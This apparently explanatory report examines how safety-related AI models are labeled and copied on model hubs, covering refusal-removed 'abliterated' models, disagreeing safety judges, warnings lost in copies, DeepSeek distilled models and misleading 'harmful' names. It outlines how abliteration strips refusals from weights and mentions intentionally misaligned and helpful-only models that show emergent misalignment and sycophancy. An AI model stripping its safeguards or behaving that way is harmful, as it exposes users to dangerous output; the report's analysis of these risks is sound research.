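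The training recipe helps explain the low score. According to *Llama 3.2 1b*, the base model's card, Meta made its chat models by putting the base model through several rounds of alignment. Each round included training on example answers and training on preferences between answers. ahczhg started from the base model, which had none of this training, and used 400 examples for the first kind and 100 for the second. The process took under an hour on a free Google service. ahczhg's card lists the 500 examples and the possibility of mistakes as limitations, and rules out production use without further safety validation.

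On this evidence, the label isn't false. A careful reader of the card would know that the model was a small experiment, but someone who saw only the name or the reseller's summary would not. The card leaves out the comparison that would have changed most people's choice.

### A refusal-removed model that still refuses

The "Abliterated" model from cazzz307 raises the opposite problem. It scored only 1.92 points below Meta's instruct model on harmful requests and slightly above it on cyberattacks. It also declined to write messages encouraging teenagers to use drugs. Either the label overstates what the edit did, or the test failed to detect its effect.

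Some evidence suggests that the label is false. To abliterate a model, an editor typically records the network's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, finds the average difference between the two, and changes the weights so that the network can no longer produce that difference. Han and Takahashi measured this difference at a middle layer of each model. In this model, it was as large as in Meta's instruct model, which suggests that the edit did little, at least at that layer. In an abliterated Qwen model with 27 billion weights, the difference was only 31% of the original, and the safety score fell by 6.35 points. However, they found that such internal measurements were only weakly related to test scores, so this evidence is not conclusive.

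The test may also have given a misleading result. The system prompt told every model to refuse unsafe requests, which may bring back refusals in a model that would otherwise comply. People who download abliterated models presumably don't add that instruction. Under the same conditions, an 8-billion-parameter model with "Uncensored" in its name scored 3.76 points *safer* than its instruct model. These results are not enough to conclude that either model is safe to offer to the public.

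A name like "abliterated" is good evidence of what the uploader tried to do but weaker evidence of the result. A single test score records a result, but only under one set of conditions. When the two disagree, as they do here, it makes sense to test the model again in the setting where it will run.

### How far to trust the scores

The judges often disagreed. Across 275,966 answers, all three gave the same label only 22.4% of the time, and any two agreed between 36.2% and 53.5% of the time. Each question had two permitted labels, so three judges choosing at random would be unanimous 25% of the time. Han and Takahashi measured this agreement on answers from models with their safety patch added, but the judges and prompts were the same as in the audit. Agreement was higher on multiple-choice questions and lower on open-ended questions about safety and cyberattacks, which are the ones that matter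 here.

Agreement below chance suggests that the judges have different biases, with some more likely than others to classify a response as a refusal. The choice of judge can therefore change the result. By majority vote, the safety patch raised the small Llama models' average safety score by 8.5 points, but the gain disappeared with either of the two smaller judges alone. A different judge might also have erased or reversed the 3.31-point gap between the Aegis model and its parent, or the 1.92-point difference for the abliterated model.

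Random errors by the judges are a less likely explanation for the larger gaps, because they would pull all the models' scores closer together and make a gap of 14 points less likely. A consistent error could produce such a gap, and the sample answers suggest what it might be. For one test set, the judges were instructed to count an attack as successful if the model "does not clearly refuse". When asked for the messages about drugs, the Aegis model wrote an unrelated line about emailing the user, and one of the coding models produced a string of exclamation marks and digits. A guard model called the request a clear violation and gave "No" as its verdict, which is the kind of output guard models are meant to give. The majority of judges counted all three answers as compliance.

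The Aegis model may therefore be both less dangerous than its score implies and less useful. When asked for the birthday of the cartoon character Pikachu, it responded with a question about the next full moon. A model that changes the subject gives a criminal little help, but it hasn't learned to recognize harmful requests either, and a better-phrased one might get a real answer. The comparison with Meta's instruct model is still valid for how often the two clearly refuse, but this audit can't show how much harm each could do.

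The cyberattack column deserves less weight than the other. As a check, Han and Takahashi had a fourth AI model label a sample of answers, and it agreed with the majority on 79.2% of answers to one set of harmful requests but only 52.5% of answers to a set about cyberattacks. They treat the sizes of the differences they found as rough and rely mainly on the direction.

### One safety text for base and instruct models

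Meta's base model has the lowest score in the table, as expected. But for its card, Han and Takahashi recorded the same safety note as for the instruct model, "Meta default safety".

This is because Meta wrote the base model's card for the whole Llama 3.2 collection. The card includes a sentence saying that the "tuned versions" use further training to "align with human preferences for helpfulness and safety". The same sentence appears on the page of Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B Instruct*, a repackaged copy of the instruct model. The sentence describes the instruct model but not the base model.

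Microsoft's model catalogue has the same overlap. Its pages for *Llama 3.2 1B* and *Llama 3.2 1B Instruct* describe the intended uses in almost identical words. Both recommend the instruction-tuned models for assistant-like chat, explain that developers can adapt the pretrained models for other tasks, and rule out the same uses.

These texts are accurate, and a reader who knows that "Llama-3.2-1B" without "Instruct" is the pretrained model can work out which sentences apply. Both this base model and the Deep Ignorance baseline, which also has a shared card, are correctly labeled but easy to misread, though there is no recorded case of anyone misreading either. The shared text does distort surveys that check whether a card discusses safety, because they will count Meta's safety work on the instruct model as applying to the base model, as Han and Takahashi's list does. As with Deep Ignorance,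 a first line identifying the version would prevent both the misreading and the miscounting.

### Empty and unfilled cards

Some faults can be confirmed without testing the model. prane-eth published a model called *Safe-LLM* with an empty model card, where Hugging Face displays the message "README.md exists but content is empty." The metadata lists only a license, a parent model and a training dataset called HarmActions, which prane-eth also made. A visitor can't tell whether the model refuses harmful actions, detects them in someone else's text, or does something else that its maker considers safe. The dataset's name doesn't answer this, because examples of harmful actions could be used for any of these purposes, or to teach a model to carry them out.

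This is a recorded label fault, the middle grade of evidence. It is a small one, since the page shows no likes and Hugging Face doesn't track the model's downloads. But a survey that only checked for a README file would count *Safe-LLM* as documented.

Missing documentation can also make a protected model hard to recognize. The user abhayesian published *LLama3_HarmBench_LAT_8*, an adapter for a Llama 3 model. HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests, and LAT stands for latent adversarial training, the method described earlier for making a safeguard harder to undo. So the adapter is probably a safeguard, or part of an experiment on one. It's unclear from the name what the 8 means, and someone who didn't know the abbreviations might guess from "Harm" that the model was trained to cause harm.

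The model card almost certainly doesn't help, because it appears to be Hugging Face's default template with the blanks unfilled. The README was uploaded together with the weights. It is 5.18 kilobytes, and the repository has a tag for a 2019 paper the template cites, on the carbon emissions of machine learning. An unrelated repository, SongTonyLi's *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-SFT-D_chosen-pref-mix3*, has the same tag and a README of exactly the same size. Two people writing their own cards would be unlikely to match on both.

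An unfilled template is in some ways worse than an empty card, because a program can count it as documentation. The standard template has a section on bias, risks and limitations, and "bias" is one of the words Chae and colleagues searched for. An unfilled template could therefore pass a keyword test for safety content without containing any facts about the model.

*LLama3_HarmBench_LAT_8* has no description, so developers searching for a model that resists attack probably don't find it. A researcher who wants to compare defenses has to track down the paper or ask the uploader which experiment the 8 refers to. A hub that hid undocumented models to protect its users would also hide this safeguard.

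## Labels lost or changed when models are copied

A developer can correct a label only on their own page. Every copy on a hub has its own name, card and metadata, and a warning appears there only if the person or script making the copy includes it.

### How a warning disappears

The account huihui-ai publishes models with refusals removed. One of them, *huihui-ai/Huihui-MoE-24B-A8B-abliterated*, has an access form that requires visitors to log in and review a list of warnings before downloading. One warning advises against using the model directly in production or public-facing products. mradermacher, an account that compresses other people's models in bulk, published smaller versions of this one. The copy's card links to the original and lists eleven files, some marked "fast, recommended", but its text contains no warnings. The warnings are only in the README's metadata, in the field for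 an access form's wording. If the copy has no access form, visitors would probably have to open the raw file to read them.

Another account, Triangle104, kept more of the original card in its copy, *Huihui-MoE-24B-A8B-abliterated-Q8_0-GGUF*. It put a note about the conversion first, then referred readers to the original card and repeated its description. Both copies kept "abliterated" in the name.

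Combining models adds another step between the reader and the original warnings. huihui-ai built one such model by joining four refusal-removed models in one network. The description calls the four "ablated", but not in the sense used in safety studies. The metadata of mradermacher's copy lists only the combined model as its parent, so a reader must go back two steps to reach any of the four. If their cards had different warnings, huihui-ai would have had to decide which to keep.

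An adapter starts out with a clearer label, because it can't run without its parent. For example, wiwu2390's *qwen-coder-insecure-test* contains a 1.07-gigabyte adapter and a small configuration file, which in this format normally names the parent. But users can merge an adapter into its parent by saving the sum of the two as a single new set of weights. The new model runs without the adapter or its configuration file and looks like any other full-size model, so visitors learn of the change only if the uploader mentions it.

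Names can also change between libraries. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) traced a compressed copy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 from Ollama's library and found the identical file in two Hugging Face repositories with unrelated names. A third upload had the same weights in a file that differed in other ways. A file hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, identifies the first two matches, but finding the third requires comparing the weights.

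The last step is an application's settings. tomey265, in *qwen-coder-my*, published a coding model with a refusal-removed parent. The name and the tags, such as "coding" and "quantized", don't show this. It appears only in the metadata line that names the parent, "huihui_ai/qwen2.5-coder-abliterate:14b". That is written in Ollama's style, so Hugging Face may not be able to link it to the parent's page. The page also offers a command for Hermes, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on a computer:

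```
hermes config set model.default tomey265/qwen-coder-my
```

After someone runs this command, the settings contain only the new name. A colleague who later uses the same computer would have no reason to suspect that the default model lacks refusals. The word "my" suggests that tomey265 made the copy for personal use, and there is no record of it misleading anyone.

Alexchuang's *cgcengine-models* repository contains several unrelated models. The page's command for OpenClaw, an agent program, identifies the model by account, repository and compression code. The code matches a file with "abliterated" in its name, so the command would probably install that model, but the word doesn't appear in the command.

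### An intentionally unsafe model and its namesakes

Safety researchers' own models go through the same steps. *Emergent Misalignment* trained a coding model on insecure code to study how such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics. Hugging Face's *Qwen Coder Insecure* page has a one-line warning that the model is "not suited for production workloads". The warning is in the card's text, and the card has no metadata, so a script like mradermacher's, which seems to carry over metadata and replace the text, would probably lose the warning.

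Some copies keep the warning. At least one re-upload on Hugging Face has it word for word. The reseller Featherless kept its substance in *emergent-misalignment/Qwen-Coder-Insecure* (2025), which states that the model is not intended for production use. But Featherless' *itea1001/Qwen-Coder-Insecure-e15* (2026), a listing for a similarly named model, recommends that model for coding tasks and advertises "robust performance". The name suggests that itea1001 also trained it on insecure code, but the listing doesn't confirm this.

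The name is ambiguous even when someone copies it correctly. The user norabelrose published an attempt to reproduce the original model under the same name, *Qwen-Coder-Insecure*. According to its card, the reproduction doesn't give misaligned answers to the original researchers' questions, for unknown reasons. The full repository names differ only in the account name, so a compressed copy called "Qwen-Coder-Insecure-GGUF" could be of either model. A researcher who tested a detector of misaligned models on the reproduction by mistake might conclude that the detector doesn't work.

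### What derivatives inherit

The best hub-wide evidence is the map of 1.86 million models by Laufer and colleagues. When a parent model and its derivative both had cards, the derivative's card was about 5,000 characters shorter on average, or roughly half as long. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". This wording appeared on fine-tunes and adapters, whose training software often writes a card, but not on merges or compressed copies.

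Some of this difference may not be a loss. Models with many derivatives often come from companies that write long cards, so a hobbyist's card could be shorter without leaving out anything important. Laufer and colleagues also measured the length of cards, not their warnings, and a short card can still have a warning at the top.

Licenses are a better test, because a license is a single metadata field and the parent's terms may legally bind the derivative's developer. In 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the two models had different licenses. The changes were mostly from restrictive licenses, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. The Gemma license prohibits some uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Apache 2.0 and MIT don't restrict use in this way, so a developer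 who sees "MIT" on a Gemma derivative would not learn about the restrictions from the label.

Some uploaders may have had permission to change the license. But if a field with legal force changes this often, ordinary safety warnings are probably lost or changed at least as often, though nobody has measured this. The figures also leave out derivatives with no recorded parent, which are likely to have the worst labels.

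### Thousands of refusal-removed copies

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) has the largest count of copies in one category. The AI security company's September study covers models with refusals removed. The researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and checked everything published by 15 prolific accounts. They found 17,727 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026, then used GPT-5 to classify each one and excluded the 30.3% it labeled false positives. The remaining 12,360 included 3,471 original refusal-removed models and 8,164 compressed copies, and the rest were merges and datasets.

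Originals have an average of 2.4 copies each, but huihui-ai's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while everyone else's average about 1.9. Three accounts made 52% of the copies: mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364). 10a Labs describe RichardErkhov's refusal-removed copies as incidental, part of a conversion operation with more than 26,000 models. Someone converting that many models is unlikely to read each model card.

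A correction to the original model's card therefore doesn't reach the copies. If huihui-ai found that one of its models gave dangerous medical advice and added a warning to the card, the copies' cards would stay the same until their owners changed them, because they are separate files. Links to the original help only if readers follow them and the original is still there. Copies also spread to other platforms. For example, cnb.cool hosts a page for compressed copies of a Qwen model with its refusals removed, with links back to huihui-ai and mradermacher on Hugging Face. Neither Hugging Face nor huihui-ai can edit that page.

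The concentration also makes the problem easier to fix. If the busiest accounts changed their scripts to copy warnings into the visible card, about half of new copies might have them, even without a hub-wide rule for passing safety metadata to derivatives. The edit note on mradermacher's copy, "auto-patch README.md", suggests this account already updates cards automatically. Triangle104's account and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the study's data collection.

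These counts are all approximate, because GPT-5 classified each repository once and 10a Labs did not check the results against human judgments or measure the classifier's error rate. The search method is a bigger limitation for studying labels. It found most models through keywords, so it would probably miss a copy that had lost every sign of its origin. The 8,164 copies are therefore mostly ones that kept at least part of their labels. Even among the repositories the search found, 6.3% had an unidentifiable base model, mainly because they were repackaged under custom names without parent metadata.

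10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use, recommend or default to refusal-removed models. Of the applications' READMEs, 43% mention Ollama and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. These figures only count mentions, and an application that mentions Ollama may still use a file from Hugging Face. But they suggest that many developers get these models with a short command and may not open the original card.

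The study measures deliberate use and doesn't record mistakes. 10a Labs classified 411 of the applications as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, but considers the missing safeguards a deliberate choice in both groups. That may not be true of every ambiguous application. About 16% of the applications process documents, which often doesn't require a model without refusals. And 30% use the Dolphin family of models, which 10a Labs says is popular mainly because it is readily available in Ollama's library. Some developers may have chosen Dolphin for convenience without thinking about refusals, but the study provides no evidence either way.

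### Copies that work differently from the original

Even a copy with an accurate name may not behave like the model its developers tested. Patodiya ran 305 compressed and uncompressed files from Ollama's library on programming tasks and found seven that failed almost every task. Six solved none of 164 tasks, and the seventh solved six. All seven produced text at normal speed without crashing, and the library's pages had no warning about them.

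Patodiya then rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got identical compressed weights, so the files weren't corrupted. The problem was how the compression rounded the weights. One method uses sample text to estimate which rounding errors matter most. At the strongest compression level, a 3-billion-weight Qwen coding model solved no tasks without this method and between 106 and 113 with it. The library's pages didn't list the method used, so users couldn't tell from a model's name and compression level whether it would work.

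In another case, a copy was missing its chat template, the format that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. In Patodiya's tests, the model solved 16 programming tasks without the correct template and 98 with it. Refusal training also relies on a chat format, so a missing template might weaken refusals too, but Patodiya did not test this.

### DeepSeek-R1 under a short name

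DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with six smaller models. It made the smaller ones by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, a process called distillation, which it marked in names such as "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B". Ollama put them all in its library as "deepseek-r1", distinguished only by size. The command `ollama run deepseek-r1` runs a 5.2-gigabyte model with 8 billion weights, distilled onto Qwen3. To get the 404-gigabyte original, users have to type `deepseek-r1:671b`.

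Ollama's page states this difference. It gives the full name "DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B" directly above the short command and explains distillation in a separate section. The technical details on Ollama's page for the 8B version also list the architecture as Qwen3. The short command omits this label, which matters most to people who copy the command from somewhere else.

Some people mistook the small models for DeepSeek R1 itself. When grinich posted *How to run DeepSeek R1 locally* on the forum Hacker News, one commenter objected that the small models "are NOT the DeepSeek R1" and was surprised by how much confusion there was online. Sleeping Robots' *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama*, a blog post openly hostile to Ollama, reports a flood of posts from people who thought they were running R1 at home. It also reports that Ollama received two requests to list the models separately and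 closed both as duplicates without fixing the problem. The post's suggestion that Ollama dropped "Distill" to attract downloads is speculation.

The programmer Simon Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528* that the short name `deepseek-r1:8b` had also changed meaning, fetching a Llama-based model one week and a Qwen3-based one the next. He recommended a longer name as a safer choice, then added a correction because the longer name fetched a larger, less compressed file than the short one did.

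A safety result for R1 doesn't carry over to the distilled models because they have their own architecture and weights, and whatever refusal training the models they were built from had. They only learned to imitate R1's answers. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested the six original distilled models on risky questions in Chinese. The earlier *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) has results for the full R1 on the same measures. The table lists each model under the size name it had in Ollama's library before the update that Willison described.

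| Name after "deepseek-r1:" | Model tested | Refused | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 671b | DeepSeek-R1 | 67.60% | 0.00% |
| 70b | Distilled Llama | 55.08% | 3.46% |
| 32b | Distilled Qwen | 62.85% | 0.86% |
| 14b | Distilled Qwen | 59.40% | 1.30% |
| 8b | Distilled Llama | 59.40% | 3.02% |
| 7b | Distilled Qwen | 60.48% | 3.02% |
| 1.5b | Distilled Qwen | 58.96% | 7.13% |

The full model refused most often and gave no harmful answers, while the smallest gave harmful answers to about one question in fourteen. Someone who read the full model's result and then ran a small "deepseek-r1" would overestimate its safety. Zhang and colleagues also cite a separate test by a Cisco subsidiary and the University of Pennsylvania in which all 50 harmful prompts succeeded against R1, but that result doesn't establish how a distilled model would respond to them. None of these tests covers the Qwen3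 model that now runs under the short name, because DeepSeek released it later.

Zhang and colleagues may have compared one distilled model with the wrong parent. They measured the effect of distillation by comparing each distilled model with its parent, and for the 8B Llama model they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But according to the license notes on Ollama's page, the parent was the base model. If so, the small drop in refusals they found, from 60.69% to 59.40%, is a difference between two models trained from the same base, not the effect of distillation. Base models usually refuse less than instruct models, so distillation may have made this one refuse more.

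## Accurate labels misunderstood

The account activeDap has published a small language model called "Llama-3.2-3B_hh_harmful" on Hugging Face. It is Meta's Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned on a dataset called "sft-harm-data". The listing from the reseller Featherless, *activeDap/Llama-3.2-3B_hh_harmful* (2025), describes it as a model "with enhanced safety considerations regarding harmful content generation".

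The model's training answers were probably meant to be harmless, so readers who take "harmful" in its name literally are the most likely to misunderstand it. To them, Featherless may seem to have seriously misread the name and recommended a model trained on harmful material as a safer choice. Featherless' description also claims a safety benefit without citing any test, which is a separate problem.

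### What "harmful" refers to

The "sft" in the dataset's name stands for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. A model trained on a dataset full of harmful requests can therefore learn either to refuse them or to comply, depending on the answers. In one preference dataset on Hugging Face, a request to teach someone cyberbullying comes with a refusal marked "chosen" and an answer marked "rejected" that starts explaining how to do it. Training on the rejected answers would teach a model to comply.

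activeDap's model card, *Llama-3.2-3B Fine-tuned on sft-harm-data*, gives the learning rate, the number of steps and the training time (20.43 seconds), but not which kind of answer the model learned from. The card also seems to be a reused template, since its citation is for UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, and its sample code loads a model with a different name from the one on the page.

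*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to choose training examples, provides the missing context. Giyeong Oh and Jaehyun Park, who both co-wrote it, are listed as members on the account's Hugging Face profile, *Language AL*. The study used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people compared two answers to the same prompt and marked the better one. The dataset has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. Oh and colleagues began by fine-tuning each model on the preferred answers from one part.

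activeDap also published a matching model, described in Featherless' *activeDap/Llama-3.2-3B_hh_helpful* (2025), so "helpful" and "harmful" most likely name the two parts of HH-RLHF. The odd choice of word has a precedent. Oh and colleagues prepared their data with a recipe from Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, who introduce one of their tasks as "Harmlessness" and then label its results "Harmfulness". Oh and colleagues use both words for the same setting too. To people working on this data, "harmful" was apparently just shorthand for the topic.

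The models don't match the paper exactly. The learning rate, batch size and maximum text length are the same, but 35 steps of 64 examples make only 2,240 examples, and the paper reports 10,000. One possible explanation is packing, in which the training software joins several short examples into one sequence to save time. Gemma's step count supports this, since Featherless lists 36 steps for the Gemma version and 35 for the Llama versions, with the same batch size. Separate examples from the same dataset should give every model the same number of steps, but packing can change the number because Gemma and Llama divide text into tokens differently.

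A model card should make this investigation unnecessary. Anyone judging a model's safety needs to know whether it learned from harmful or harmless answers, and activeDap's card omits this. By the definitions used here, the model is therefore mislabeled, even though its name may accurately refer to the dataset.

### Four descriptions of one dataset

activeDap fine-tuned at least four models on sft-harm-data. Featherless sells access to all of them, and its descriptions give quite different impressions. The other listings are Featherless' *activeDap/Llama-3.1-8B_hh_harmful* (2025), Featherless' *activeDap/Qwen3-1.7B_hh_harmful* (2025) and a page for the Gemma version.

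| Model | Featherless' description | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | "Enhanced safety considerations" | Applications that need some content moderation or safety alignment, and research |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "Enhanced safety characteristics" | Applications that benefit from training on harmful-content data |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Specializes in responding to harmful prompts | Research in a controlled setting |
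| Gemma-2B | Focuses on "understanding or generating" responses to harmful prompts | Research on harmful content and safety |

A customer comparing these pages would conclude that the two Llama models are safer choices for a product and that the Qwen model is meant for research. Nothing in the listed training details supports this distinction. For the 8B Llama model, Featherless treats the dataset's name as "indicating a focus on safety or harmful content mitigation". For Gemma, it says only that the same dataset suggests a focus on responses to harmful prompts, which could mean recognizing them or complying with them. The descriptions seem to be guesses based on the dataset's name, and the guesses differ from model to model.

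Software may have written Featherless's model descriptions. Featherless adds models to its catalogue automatically, and describing tens of thousands by hand would take a great deal of work. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the listings don't identify a writer.

Other listings show that Featherless doesn't always interpret "harm" as "harm prevention". Featherless' *wesjos/Qwen3-4B-harmfull* (2025) describes a model trained to demonstrate responses that might be considered harmful. The description is more explicit for a model with a more explicit name. Featherless' *DreamFast/Qwen3-4B-2507-Instruct-Uncensored-HauhauCS-Aggressive-Safetensor-Benchmark* (2026) states that the model's safety alignment has been removed and that it refused none of the harmful requests in a standard test.

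The most careful description is of a model whose card is mostly unfilled. Featherless' *AlignmentResearch/hr_sdf_exclude_Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct_v1_merged* (2025) warns that the card lacks details of the training, test results and intended uses, and that the model's risks are not yet defined. The model's name means little to an outsider, and someone guessing from the name of the account that published it, AlignmentResearch, might well have called the model aligned. activeDap's card also left out the most important fact, but it had a dataset name and some training statistics, which were enough to build a confident description on.

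The danger is greatest for a developer who follows Featherless's suggestion to use the 3B model where the original Llama-3.2-3B might produce undesirable output. The original is a base model, so the developer may be choosing between two models with little or no refusal training. The listing doesn't mention Meta's instruct model of the same size, which would be the obvious alternative.

### Why harmlessness data may not make a model safe

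Even if activeDap used the preferred answers from the harmlessness data, the resulting models aren't necessarily safe. In the dataset's card, Anthropic explains that the data are meant for training preference models, which score answers, and warns that training a chat model directly on them is likely to make it harmful.

The "chosen" answer in a preference dataset is only the better of two. If both answers to a question about stealing a car contain useful advice, the annotator still has to choose one, and the less detailed answer becomes the "chosen" one. A scoring model can learn from this comparison that less advice is better, but a chat model trained to copy the chosen answer learns to give the advice.

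Xu et al. and Oh et al. both fine-tuned chat models on the dataset's preferred answers, against the advice on its card. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because both groups used the fine-tuned models as a starting point for further training on preferences, and neither offered them as finished assistants. Someone who gets an "hh_harmful" model from a reseller probably gets only the starting point.

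The further training made a large difference on the studies' own measures. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with Gemma-2B, the fine-tuned model's answers on the harmlessness task beat the reference answers 51.2% of the time. Adding their new method raised this to 97.7%. Oh and colleagues compared their later models with the fine-tuned starting models, using GPT-5-mini as the judge. On the harmlessness task, it chose the later model on average between 65% and 86% of the time. Its instructions also covered helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, so these figures reflect more than safety.

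Win rates like these are also easy to misread. Xu and colleagues used a small scorer, RM-deberta, both to label the training data and to judge the results. Oh and colleagues tried the same scorer and found that a model could win more than 90% of comparisons while its general abilities collapsed. One of the collapsed models answered a question about what naphthalene does by saying that the election wasn't rigged.

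A scorer designed for safety had a similar problem. In one run with Gemma-2B, answers averaged 206 characters at first, but all 16 sampled at step 500 were empty. The win rate had still risen above 70%. An uploader could truthfully list that figure under "harmlessness" on a model card, and someone reading it could mistake a model that doesn't answer for a good, safe assistant.

### Other words that invite mistakes

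In computer security, a "baseline" is often the minimum set of protections that every system must have, but in a safety study it is usually the model without the protection being studied. An IT administrator who sees a model labeled "baseline" could therefore assume that it meets a minimum standard, when its makers meant that it lacked the protection they were studying.

In research, "baseline" doesn't always mean "untreated". Oh and colleagues' baseline method chose training examples at random, and they compared it with choosing examples by the model's uncertainty. Models trained on the random examples got the same amount of harmlessness training as the others, and some did better. With GPT-5-mini as judge, the Qwen baseline won 85% of comparisons against the starting model, and the uncertainty-based version won 66%.

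activeDap has published a model called "harm-bpo_gemma2b_random_68740f7b", which probably comes from this random condition. A reader familiar with the Deep Ignorance suite could easily get it wrong, because "random-init" in that suite indicates a network with random starting weights. Here "random" most likely describes the choice of examples, and the model has been through two stages of training.

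A project's title can also mislead readers who take it to describe every model the project produced. The *LLM Safety Alignment* project on Hugging Face hosts an experiment in repairing the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's safety. The researcher tested each version on 550 harmful prompts and used another AI model to judge the responses.

| Version | Unsafe answers out of 550 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 26 |
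| After fine-tuning | 117 |
| Repair at half strength | 102 |
| Repair at full strength | 200 |
| Repair reversed | 356 |

The repair shifts the model's weights in a direction that is supposed to lead from harmful to safe behavior. At half strength it helped slightly, but at full strength it made the model much worse. The researcher suggests the adjustment was too big, since it was about as large as the entire change made by fine-tuning. The researcher also deliberately reversed the direction as a check, and the sharp rise in unsafe answers showed that the direction itself was right.

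In a project named for safety alignment, the untreated version gave the fewest unsafe answers, though it also did very poorly on the medical questions the researcher used to measure usefulness. The write-up openly reports the treatment's failure, but someone who saw only the title in search results would not know about it.

"Hardened" can refer to a process or to its result. Hugging Face's *Qwen3-8B-hardened* (2026) went through an automated hardening program, which scans a model for weaknesses, trains it to refuse more firmly, and scans it again. The scans found no vulnerabilities before or after training, so the program reported a reduction of 0.0% and the status "needs work". The original model may have passed all of the more than 80 probes, or the scan may not have worked properly. Either way, the model doesn't meet the definition of "hardened" given earlier, because no test shows that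 it resists anything better than its parent does. The card displays the failed result at the top, but many people will see only the name.

Specialists can also misunderstand the label "helpful-only", which describes models that developers train to be helpful without also training them to refuse harmful requests. Researchers use these models in experiments where refusals would get in the way. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that existing ones often don't behave like an ordinary assistant minus the refusals, as the label might suggest. Some show emergent misalignment, meaning they misbehave in ways unrelated to their training, and others still refuse some requests. Most are also sycophantic, hard to steer and inconsistent in character.

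These flaws could spoil an experiment, because "helpful-only" accurately describes how developers trained a model but is a poor guide to how it behaves. Suppose a researcher uses a helpful-only model as the "normal" control in a test for hidden bad intentions. If the control is itself misaligned, the test will seem unable to tell good models from bad ones. The same study found that the flaws aren't inevitable, and that adding questions about character to the training can reduce them.

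A developer may mistake a guard model for a safe assistant, and a test meant for assistants may make a guard model look dangerous. This happened in Han and Takahashi's audit, where most of the judges counted a guard's correct verdict as compliance.

### How many mistaken uses are on record

None of these cases is a clear record of someone mistaking a safety artifact for something else and then using it, and none is known to have led to harm. The table grades the main cases, including three from earlier sections.

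| Case | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|
| activeDap's card, which omits the kind of answers used in training | Recorded label fault |
| Featherless' safety claims for two of activeDap's models, with no test cited | Recorded label fault |
| *Safe-LLM*, with its empty card | Recorded label fault |
| The Deep Ignorance baseline, with a card written for the whole suite | Plausible risk |
| The copied warning about Qwen-Coder-Insecure, which a script could drop | Plausible risk |
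| *Qwen3-8B-hardened* | Plausible risk |
| The failed repairs in *LLM Safety Alignment* | Plausible risk |
| A helpful-only model used as a normal control | Plausible risk |

Three other cases come close to a recorded mistaken use. The judges in Han and Takahashi's audit treated a guard model's verdict as an assistant's answer, but they were following their instructions, and the researchers may have included the guard knowingly. Zhang and colleagues may have compared a distilled DeepSeek model with an instruct model instead of with its parent, the base model. If so, they confused a model that had refusal training with one that didn't, but neither is a safety artifact. Some people thought they were running the full DeepSeek-R1 at home, which didn't involve a safety artifact either. Their confusion is the best documented of all, and it shows that people do run the wrong model because of its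 name.

The count of zero is not an estimate of how often mistakes happen, because the cases here come mainly from model cards, catalogue listings and papers. Users would be more likely to report a mix-up in a hub discussion, a GitHub issue or a correction to a paper, and a systematic search of those places could well find some.

Such mistakes may be rare. Most safety artifacts have few downloads, and many of the people who download them probably found them through the paper and know what they are getting. Developers building a product tend to start from a well-known model instead of one called "hh_harmful". A developer who did pick the wrong model would often notice during testing, since many research models are small and bad at conversation.

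But mistakes could also be common and go unreported. People may not notice them. If a small chatbot gives a dangerous answer, its owner will probably blame the model's size or the prompt's wording before checking whether the weights came from an experiment's control group. A researcher who discovers the wrong checkpoint before publication can rerun the test and never mention it, and a company that discovers it after a complaint has good reason to keep quiet.

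activeDap's 3B model had 93 downloads in the month shown on its card, and Featherless' page for it had no reviews. The available evidence could mean that nobody relied on the promise of enhanced safety, or that someone did and never found a reason to question it.

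## How people choose models and read model cards

A warning in a model card protects someone only if they reach the card, notice the warning, understand it, believe it and act on it.

Several teams have interviewed people about how they choose models, and one has watched people work through a model card while thinking aloud. There seems to be no published eye-tracking or click study of model cards, and no experiment on whether a safety warning changes which model people pick. The two most detailed studies date from 2022 and 2023, when the most common architecture on Hugging Face was BERT, which analyzes text and can't hold a conversation. They are still useful for understanding how people read model cards, but less so for what people look for now.

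### Choosing a model before reading about it

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 of the hub's most prolific uploaders, mostly engineers and technical leads. The interviewees described much the same process: they decided whether an existing model would do, looked for candidates, downloaded a few, tested them and deployed the best. To choose between candidates, most treated popularity as a sign that the community trusted a model. They commonly started from models by companies such as Google and Meta.

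Ten of the 12 complained that model pages left out details they needed. Details requested by several people included the training data, training logs, hardware requirements and running costs. Refusals and harmful output weren't on that list, which makes sense for people who mostly used models to classify text or images. Three people raised security or privacy risks, and one of them worried about models trained with malicious intent.

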